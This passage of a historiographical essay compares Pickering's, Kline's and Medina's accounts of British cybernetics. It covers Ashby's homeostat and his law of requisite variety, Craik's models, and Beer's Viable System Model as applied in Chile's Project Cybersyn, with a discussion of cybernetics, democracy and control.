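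Ashby was interested in computers too. In 1946, before he built the homeostat, he asked the National Physical Laboratory whether its planned digital computer would suit models of the brain. Turing replied that it would, and advised him to use it "instead of building a special machine". The laboratory was slow to build its computer, and Ashby finished the homeostat first, but his notebooks show that he was still considering a digital version in 1948. So Ashby, who made Pickering's favourite machine, thought that a program might have done the same job. Pickering partly answers this in his 2024 chapter, where he says that the arrangement of the hardware can matter more than the hardware itself, and that robots of both kinds use many of the same parts. This is reasonable, but it implies that computers as such don't belong on the wrong side of his contrast.

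### Craik's models

Bates's notes for the club's first meeting include the words "No Craik", underlined three times. Craik had died in a cycling accident on the last day of the war in Europe, aged 31, and someone at the meeting proposed naming the club after him. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), Craik argued that the mind is a kind of machine that builds small-scale models of reality. An animal with such a model can try out several actions in its head, choose the best, and prepare for a situation before it arises.

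This is a very influential representational theory of the brain. Husbands and Holland think Craik was the first to state it in detail. They also trace part of early artificial intelligence to him, because the proposal for the Dartmouth conference included the idea of getting computers to build such models. The approach that Pickering sets against British cybernetics therefore came partly from Craik, whom the British cyberneticians admired most.

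Pickering does mention Craik in his opening chapter, where he quotes McCulloch's remark that Craik always wanted to understand "the go of it", meaning the mechanism that connects inputs to outputs. The remark fits Craik's work as a builder of apparatus, but it leaves out what he thought the mechanism in the head was for.

In his 1944 letter to Craik about the book, Ashby suggested that Craik make his idea of a model exact by using the mathematical concept of isomorphism, in which the parts of two systems match one to one and so do the relations between them. He expected isomorphism to become as important to psychology as velocity is to physics. If Ashby had thought models were the wrong way to understand the brain, he would probably have said so in this letter.

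Four years later, Ashby wrote the sentence about the acting machine on which Pickering relies. It ends, "it gets information and then it does something about it." Pickering quotes this part too, but bases his argument only on the acting. Ashby probably meant "information" in the ordinary sense, since Shannon's theory had only just appeared, but he was still describing a brain that needs to find something out before it acts. Craik would have agreed, and added that the brain uses what it finds out to keep its model up to date. His models exist to guide action, so a representational brain can also be a performative one. At least for Craik and the Ashby of 1944, the difference between the two is one of emphasis.

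### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's best-known result, set out in his 1956 textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, connects information with action. It uses variety, the number of different states a system can be in. Suppose that eight different disturbances can hit a system and a regulator has two responses, A and B. The letters *a* to *h* stand for the possible outcomes.

| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
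|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome if the regulator chooses A | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* | *f* | *g* | *h* |
| Outcome if the regulator chooses B | *e* | *f* | *g* | *h* | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |

A regulator that always chose A would leave all eight outcomes possible. One that chooses A for disturbances 1 to 4 and B for 5 to 8 limits the outcomes to *a*, *b*, *c* or *d*. Four is the minimum because no outcome appears twice in the same row, so with two rows each outcome can cover at most two of the eight disturbances. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of 3 and the responses a variety of 1, which leaves the outcomes with a variety of at least 2. To hold the system to a single outcome, the regulator would need at least eight responses, which is why the result is usually summarized as "only variety can destroy variety".

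The law depends on different disturbances giving different outcomes under any one response. A good bridge doesn't meet this condition, because it has only one response, standing still, and survives eight kinds of weather. Bridges are also Pickering's example of engineering that doesn't adapt. The law applies where being solid is not enough and the system has to do different things at different times, and Pickering is interested in those cases.

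The law gives good support to Kline's emphasis on information. A regulator that chose between A and B by coin toss would have the same two responses, but all eight outcomes could still occur. To be useful, it needs one bit of information about whether the disturbance is one of the first four or one of the last four. Ashby himself related the law to a theorem of Shannon's on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message.

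But the regulator needs only one bit out of three. It doesn't have to identify which of the eight disturbances has arrived, and the only picture of the world it needs is a division of them into two halves. Its success depends entirely on what it does. That is close to Pickering's performative brain, and the homeostat is closer still, because the relay in each unit detects only whether the magnet has swung too far. So the law supports both historians on how a brain works, and it suggests that performance and information are less opposed than Pickering makes them.

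Ashby's law gives less support to Pickering's claim that the world is unknowable, because whoever wrote its table knew every disturbance and outcome in advance. Nobody can draw up such a table for a world that can always surprise us, although the law's limit still holds for anyone acting in it. Pickering mostly uses variety to explain why things are hard. In his 2024 chapter he cites Ashby's finding that the time a set of homeostats needs to settle grows exponentially with the set's variety and soon exceeds the age of the universe. In the 2025 talk he recalls a session on policing the internet and says he took Ashby's law to mean that the "bad actors" will always have more variety than the police.

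### One cybernetics or several

Ashby's work can fit into a history of information or a history of performance. Kline's general explanation for cases like this is that there were several competing versions of cybernetics, and that it matters which one people chose. In a Cambridge seminar, *The Disunity of Cybernetics and the Digital*, Kline (2017) connected this thesis with a broader argument about the disunity of science and treated the word "digital" in the same way.

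In the full article, published in 2020, Kline compares Bateson with four American social scientists who built cybernetic models: Herbert Simon, who worked on economics and management, the psychologist George Miller, the political scientist Karl Deutsch and the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Historians usually divide the field into first-order cybernetics, which studies systems from the outside, and a later second-order cybernetics, which includes the observer. Kline thinks this division hides how much the first-order models differed among themselves, and Bateson worked on both sides of it.

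Wiener's letters show that a social scientist who wanted to be cybernetic could get his approval for borrowing his concepts but be rebuffed over the mathematics. He doubted that social scientists had long enough runs of data for his mathematics of prediction. Yet he wrote to Deutsch, as Swann reports from Kline's book, that social systems and machines obeyed the "same grammar", and Deutsch used the letter to support his work on government. In 1954, according to Auerbach, Wiener bluntly dismissed the economics of Simon and a colleague in a letter to them.

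Pickering is not far from Kline on the past, though he seems at first to hold the opposite view. He says that Ashby, Walter and the rest were all doing their own things, and the opening chapter of *The Cybernetic Brain* already describes cybernetics as multiple and protean. Yet in the 2025 talk he calls their projects part of "a single unitary paradigm", despite admitting that he made up the story that links his cyberneticians. He says that one aim of the book was to put the pieces of a fragmented field back together, because "unity is strength".

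Pickering thus wants this unity for the future, and as a proposal to today's cyberneticians it does not have to match what Ashby thought in 1950. It is weaker as history. Kline's question about what people gain and lose by choosing one version of cybernetics applies to historians too. Pickering's version clearly links robots, psychiatry, management and art, which Kline's doesn't attempt, but it leaves out Barlow and Hick, Craik's models, and a good part of Ashby, which are large omissions for a history of the brain in British cybernetics.

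Pickering (2016) reviewed Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* in *Metascience*. Kline has cited Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain* for the history of cybernetics in psychiatry, music, art and architecture. According to Auerbach, Kline's book also discusses echoes of cybernetics in the work of Pickering and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Pickering is therefore partly a subject of Kline's history, which is fair because he says he wants to carry on the science.

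Reviewers disagree about which book is better. Auerbach prefers Kline's and calls Pickering's "flawed", without saying how. Swann thinks Pickering offers a theoretical argument for why cybernetics matters and that Kline doesn't. He also finds only one mention of Beer in Kline's book, and Auerbach notes that the book leaves out Project Cybersyn. Pickering's 2024 chapter on Britain, in turn, lists Medina but not Kline in its references.

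## Control and politics: Medina's Cybersyn and Pickering's

The word "control" in Wiener's definition of cybernetics has worried people ever since, because it usually means that some people give orders and others obey. According to Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, Beer instead defined control as self-regulation, a system's ability to adapt to internal and external changes and so survive. He dismissed the usual kind as crude coercion. Coercion also tends to fail, since by Ashby's law a boss who wants to dominate people needs a response to everything they might do to get round the rules.

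Pickering draws a similar contrast between the thermostat, which cancels departures from a set value, and the homeostat, which adapts to a world it can't predict. But the homeostat has a set value too. Ashby was thinking of things like blood temperature, which an animal must keep within limits to survive. So the two machines serve the same kind of purpose by different means.

This difference matters because a machine that can rearrange itself may survive a fault that its designer never thought of. But we can conclude very little about politics from it. A firm that worked like a homeostat to keep its profits within limits would put its workers through one reorganisation after another whenever profits fell, until profits recovered. The workers might well prefer a firm whose structure stayed fixed, as a thermostat's does.

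The political questions are who chooses the limits and who has to change to stay within them. Pickering sees this at least in part. In his 2006 paper, he asks what an organisation built on Beer's ideas would try to hold constant, and says that Beer didn't want the people at the top to decide this alone. If an organisation worked like that, its control would differ from domination in more than its methods. Project Cybersyn was Beer's one big chance to build such an organisation from scratch.

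### The Viable System Model

In the 1950s, Beer shared the fashionable hope of an automatic factory with no workers. He thought the usual designs were like a dog with its spinal cord cut below the brain, which still has reflexes but can't learn. By 1960 he had a partial version of something better at a steel mill called Templeborough, where clerks reduced each day's figures to twelve variables, six about the mill and six about its economic surroundings. A homeostat was supposed to balance the two sets, but nobody had a suitable one, so the managers did the balancing while Beer looked for a living substitute. He tried feeding iron filings to water fleas to communicate with them by magnet, but they excreted the iron and fouled the water.

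Beer then abandoned the idea of replacing the managers and gave them the role he had planned for the pond. This design became the Viable System Model, which he set out in *Brain of the Firm* (1972). His diagram of a democratic organisation therefore developed from a plan for a factory without people. The model has five levels, based on the human nervous system.

| System | Counterpart in the body | Job in an organisation |
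|---|---|---|
| One | Limbs and organs | Does the work, in divisions that mostly run themselves |
| Two | Sympathetic nervous system | Connects the divisions and damps down conflicts between them |
| Three | Pons and medulla, in the brainstem | Manages daily operations as a whole, for example by moving resources |
| Four | Base of the brain | Watches the outside world and tests possible decisions on computer models |
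| Five | Cortex | Sets the overall direction, in negotiation with System Four |

This resembles an ordinary chain of command, except that Beer wanted the links to run both ways. System Three could refuse a plan from System Four that it found unworkable and suggest another, and the two would go on until they agreed on one. Beer called this reciprocal vetoing, and Pickering compares it to a set of homeostats settling down together.

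The model is also recursive, so each division in System One is itself a viable system with five levels. A factory would have its own System Four to look ahead and System Five to set a direction, and so would the industry that contains it. This gives the parts much of their freedom, because a factory can plan for itself instead of only sending in figures and waiting for a reply.

Beer's model limits freedom at the lower levels through an alarm signal that alerts higher management when something goes wrong below. He admitted that the alarm threatened a factory's freedom, but he thought not sending it could threaten the whole system. Medina explains that he believed freedom could be calculated and should stop where the system's stability was at risk. She adds that to newcomers this must have sounded like a slogan from *1984*.

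### What the team built in Chile

By the end of 1971, Allende's government had taken over the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries, and it now had to run them. In July of that year, Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer with the third-highest post in the state development corporation, had written to Beer for advice. Beer arrived in November. Medina, in *Project Cybersyn*, an article adapted from her book, describes the four parts of the system that followed:

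- **Cybernet** was the telex network. The state computer agency could offer time on only one mainframe, but the team found 400 telex machines that the previous government had bought and never installed. Factories could use these to send in their figures.
- **Cyberstride** was software that checked production figures against an acceptable range. It used Bayesian statistics, which revise a forecast as new data come in, to judge whether an odd figure was a blip or the start of a trend.
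- **CHECO** was a simulator of the Chilean economy, on which the government could try out long-term policies.
- **The operations room** was a hexagonal room with screens on the walls and fibreglass chairs with buttons in the armrests. The screens looked electronic, but behind them were slide projectors, and the designers drew the diagrams by hand.

Medina (2012) writes, in an excerpt from the book, that the team had working prototypes of everything except the simulator by January 1973. A temporary version of Cyberstride, by a London consulting firm, had produced its first results in March 1972, but the permanent version required Chilean researchers to study every nationalised enterprise. Allende visited the operations room on 30 December 1972, sat in a chair and pressed a button. A few days before the coup he asked to have the room moved to the presidential palace, but the move never happened.

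Pickering told Davenport that in practice Cybersyn "hardly got started". That is fair to the system as a whole, but it understates what the telex network did. In October 1972, some 40,000 truck owners went on strike to bring the government down. Flores set up command centres for transport, fuel, food and so on, and connected them by telex to the palace. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. A factory that was running out of fuel could ask a centre to find another that had some to spare. People inside and outside the project agreed that the network helped the government to survive the strike.

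This is the best evidence that any part of Cybersyn helped people adapt to a surprise. Pickering's 2006 account goes straight from the designs to the coup without mentioning it. The episode would partly have suited him, because it involved real-time action and very little theory. But the network also carried government orders down from the palace, and it didn't depend on the five-level model. "Forget technology," Flores said of the central command centre, describing it as a network of normal people. Medina thinks this is a bit too simple, because the people needed the machines.

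### What workers, engineers and the state did

Medina's account draws on Beer's papers in Liverpool, the team's telexes, and interviews with Beer and many of the Chileans. She uses them to show how socialist aims shaped the design. The government wanted more jobs, so the system did not automate labour. The American financial blockade made imported equipment hard to get, so the team relied on telex. Allende told Beer that the system must behave in a "decentralizing, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic manner".

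When Beer explained the model to Allende and came to System Five, where he had put the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, the people." Medina warns that this story comes from Beer's memory, though his interpreter confirmed it. The story is usually taken as inspiring, but Allende still occupied System Five, and Medina notes that he often equated his own leadership with the rule of the people.

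The workers did most of their adapting without Cybersyn. During the October strike they defended their factories, retooled machines and set up new ways to distribute goods. This excited Beer, who argued afterwards that workers should control the system and build the models of their own factories, since they knew them best. He also helped to design controls for the operations room that needed no typing. These were good ideas, but he wrote them up in December 1972, more than a year into the project. Medina doubts that they would have been enough. She points out that workers' representatives on committees have tended to become a new class of administrators.

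Meanwhile, the engineers were modelling the factories themselves. Their methods included time analysis and resembled Taylorism, a style of management that times tasks and gives managers more control over workers. Medina thinks the engineers could have unintentionally built into the computer the workplace relations that Allende's coalition had promised to change.

The state's control over its own factories was weaker than the newspapers feared. The *Observer* announced in January 1973 that a computer was running Chile, but Raúl Espejo, a leading member of the team, had no authority to make the factories take part, and many managers weren't convinced that they should. Still, when Cyberstride found a figure outside its range, the computer agency told the factory, the central telex room and Espejo at the same time, so the factory had no chance to fix the problem before the centre knew. Medina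 judges that the safeguards for local freedom were not very strong.

When Beer sent the team a draft speech in early 1973, Espejo replied that the Chilean revolution was about power as well as control, and that a cybernetics that ignored power might serve repression. Beer answered that he couldn't write his next book in one lecture, which was a poor reply to a very good point. By March, Beer was telling Espejo that he had been invited to build similar systems in Brazil and South Africa, both under repressive governments.

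Flores also came to think that something was missing. Years later he told Medina that his problem in Allende's cabinet had been persuading people, not variety.

### Pickering's sub-politics

Pickering is more interested in the kind of politics that Beer's model makes possible than in who did what in Santiago. He says ordinary politics is about which plan to adopt, while Beer worked on "sub-politics", the arrangements within which people argue about plans. Pickering has read many books that conclude democracy is good, and he finds Beer unusual in offering new ideas about how to build one.

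In his 2022 interview with The Santiago Boys, Pickering describes the operations room as a place for making proposals. People there would play with the models, then send an idea to the researchers at System Three, who would reply with objections and suggestions, and the factories would join in. Nobody would treat a model as final, because the economy could always surprise them. Pickering also says that Soviet planners wanted computers to optimise the economy, while Cybersyn was for exploring it. Medina draws much the same contrast and adds that Cybersyn sent only small amounts of information up to the government.

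All this describes what Beer intended. In the same interview, Pickering says that, as far as he knows, nobody fully implemented the recursive part of the model in Chile, and that information went from the production units to Santiago. He mentions this in passing, but it is a large admission, because without recursion the factories lacked the planning levels in Beer's scheme, and what remained looked more like the centralised system that the critics feared. The two-way flow of proposals also had little chance to work, since the room was a prototype and the simulator was unfinished.

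Reciprocal vetoing also requires that each side be able to say no. Medina's evidence shows that the factory managers had a veto of a kind, since they could ignore Cybersyn, and that the truck owners had a much bigger one. Neither veto appears on Beer's diagram, and Pickering's account has little room for vetoes that people exercise by refusing to take part.

Beer did have a plan for hearing from the public. Everyone would get a dial to show how pleased or displeased they were, and the total would appear on television beside a politician giving a speech. Pickering finds this endearing. But the politician could learn from the total only that people were unhappy, not why, so the dials would convey very little of a whole nation's variety.

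Beer later developed a better method, called syntegration, based on an icosahedron. Each of the solid's 30 edges represents a person and each of its 12 corners a topic, so everyone discusses two topics, and ideas travel around the figure from one small group to the next. Beer called this perfect democracy, and Pickering thinks that is hard to argue against, but the method leaves open who gets the 30 places and what happens if the people in power ignore the result.

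Pickering is fair to Cybersyn's critics. "In a way, I think both sides were right," he said in his 2010 talk. Beer took a factory's warning signal as a call for help, but a manager could take it as a reason to punish someone. Pickering complains, though, that the critics overlooked the two-way links, which were the point of the design.

Medina better explains why both sides could be right. Much of what made Beer's system democratic was a set of agreements about how people would use the machines, and such agreements are easy to change. She concludes that without them the same technology could have served many kinds of government, including a totalitarian one. One might have expected Pickering to make this point first, because if the world can always surprise us, a democratic organisation can unexpectedly turn into something else.

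The coup didn't really test the point. Pickering reports that some factions hoped to run Cybersyn as a command structure afterwards. By Medina's account, the military questioned members of the team but soon lost interest, and one soldier stabbed the operations room's slides with a knife. The new regime later sold most of the industries the system was built for.

Pickering gives a reason to keep thinking about the model after Chile. He follows it from the homeostat through the steel mill and the pond to syntegration, so the two-way links look more like something Beer cared about for decades than decoration on a government computer project. Medina covers some of the same ground, but mostly to explain what happened under Allende. The review *Transitional programme* goes further than either and calls Cybersyn the means by which Chile was to enact a workers' democracy. That is too generous, given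 how little control the workers had of it. The review also quotes a harder question from Beer about how a lower level could become socialist if the highest level around it was capitalist.

### How the historians used one another's work on Chile

Pickering used Medina's research before she published it. In his 2006 paper, he thanks "Eden Miller", the name she then used, for discussions of Beer's work in Chile. He also cites her unpublished 2002 draft, which had the same main title as her 2006 article, *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*. He calls the draft an important historical study and relies on it when he reports that critics on both left and right found Cybersyn technocratic.

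Medina in turn mentions recent work in the sociology of science that contrasts Beer's idea of control with modern attempts to govern nature. She very probably means Pickering, who makes this argument. She also writes that Beer emphasised performance rather than representation, which are Pickering's terms. So she accepts much of his reading of Beer, and her criticisms mostly concern what happened when people tried to build Cybersyn.

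Medina got the idea of the disunity of cybernetics from an unpublished paper of Kline's. The idea suits her subject well, because Beer's work differed greatly from the command-and-control systems of the American military. Kline commented on her introduction before publication and shared some archival letters with her. He later wrote that she could have done much more with Langdon Winner's essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?"

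Winner argued that designers can build politics into a technology that could have been made differently, and gave the example of low bridges on Long Island that enforced racial segregation. He also argued that some technologies, such as nuclear power, need centralised authority whatever their designers want. Kline saw both arguments in Cybersyn. Its flexible design had politics built into it, as the bridges did, while its critics talked as if it needed centralised authority, as nuclear power does. Kline's suggestion is a good one, and Medina's evidence favours the comparison with the bridges. But Beer's safeguards, unlike the height of a bridge, were not sure to last after their designer had gone.

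### Is cybernetics a science of domination?

The critics of Cybersyn were making a specific version of a much older charge. In his 2025 talk, Pickering describes a long-standing critique of cybernetics as "a science of policing". One reviewer of *The Cybernetic Brain*, who sides with Wiener, complains that Pickering avoids the cyberneticians' ambition to see the world as a god would. The reviewer thinks this ambition explains why the cyberneticians were so confident about modelling everything from one brain to the whole globe, even though they admitted their models were crude.

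This is partly right, because Beer thought that the same five-level diagram fitted a cell, a company and a state, and he eventually extended it to the cosmos. Someone can believe that each of these is unknowable and still make rather immodest claims for the diagram. Pickering openly enjoys Beer's cosmic side, but he treats it as a kind of spirituality in which people learn to live with what they can't know.

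Goodwin also reports objections from the historian Philip Mirowski and the theorist Alexander Galloway. Mirowski thinks Pickering ignores how close Beer was to the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek, and points out that the US Office of Naval Research funded Pask for fifteen years. Galloway warns against assuming that decentralised organisations are less repressive than centralised ones.

Hayek is an awkward case for Pickering, since he also believed that no planner could know enough to run an economy. When Evgeny Morozov raised this in an interview for The Santiago Boys, Pickering replied that markets are fixed and not experimental. That isn't convincing, because businesses in a market are always trying things without knowing how they will turn out. Morozov also pointed out that a polluting company could use cybernetics to get round the law, and asked whether we need some standard for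 judging such uses. Pickering wasn't sure we do. He said cybernetics opens up more ways for people to organise themselves.

But as with the homeostat, adaptation can serve almost any goal, so a standard for judging the goal has to come from somewhere else. Medina shows in detail that in Chile it came from Allende's socialism.

Pickering's main rebuttal is that cybernetics explores the unknown, which is the opposite of dominating it. In the 2010 talk he uses the philosopher Martin Heidegger's contrast between "enframing", which imposes our plans on the world and other people, and "revealing", which is open to what the world has to offer. He says that none of the projects in his talk were examples of enframing. Yet earlier in the talk he mentions Ashby's idea of "Blitz therapy", which seems to show little openness to the patient. It would give a mental patient LSD, then hypnosis, then electroshock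 under the hypnosis.

In 2025, Pickering recalled that he had gone out of his way in the book to rebut the charge of policing, then said, "But maybe I shouldn't have." The remark was partly a joke about his hosts, the Cybernetics Society, and their session on policing the internet, and he wasn't conceding that the critics were right about Beer. But he also said that cybernetics can be a police science and can be critical and constructive too, which is close to Medina's conclusion about Cybersyn. This position is easier to defend than the book's rebuttal because it doesn't require cybernetics to be harmless by nature.
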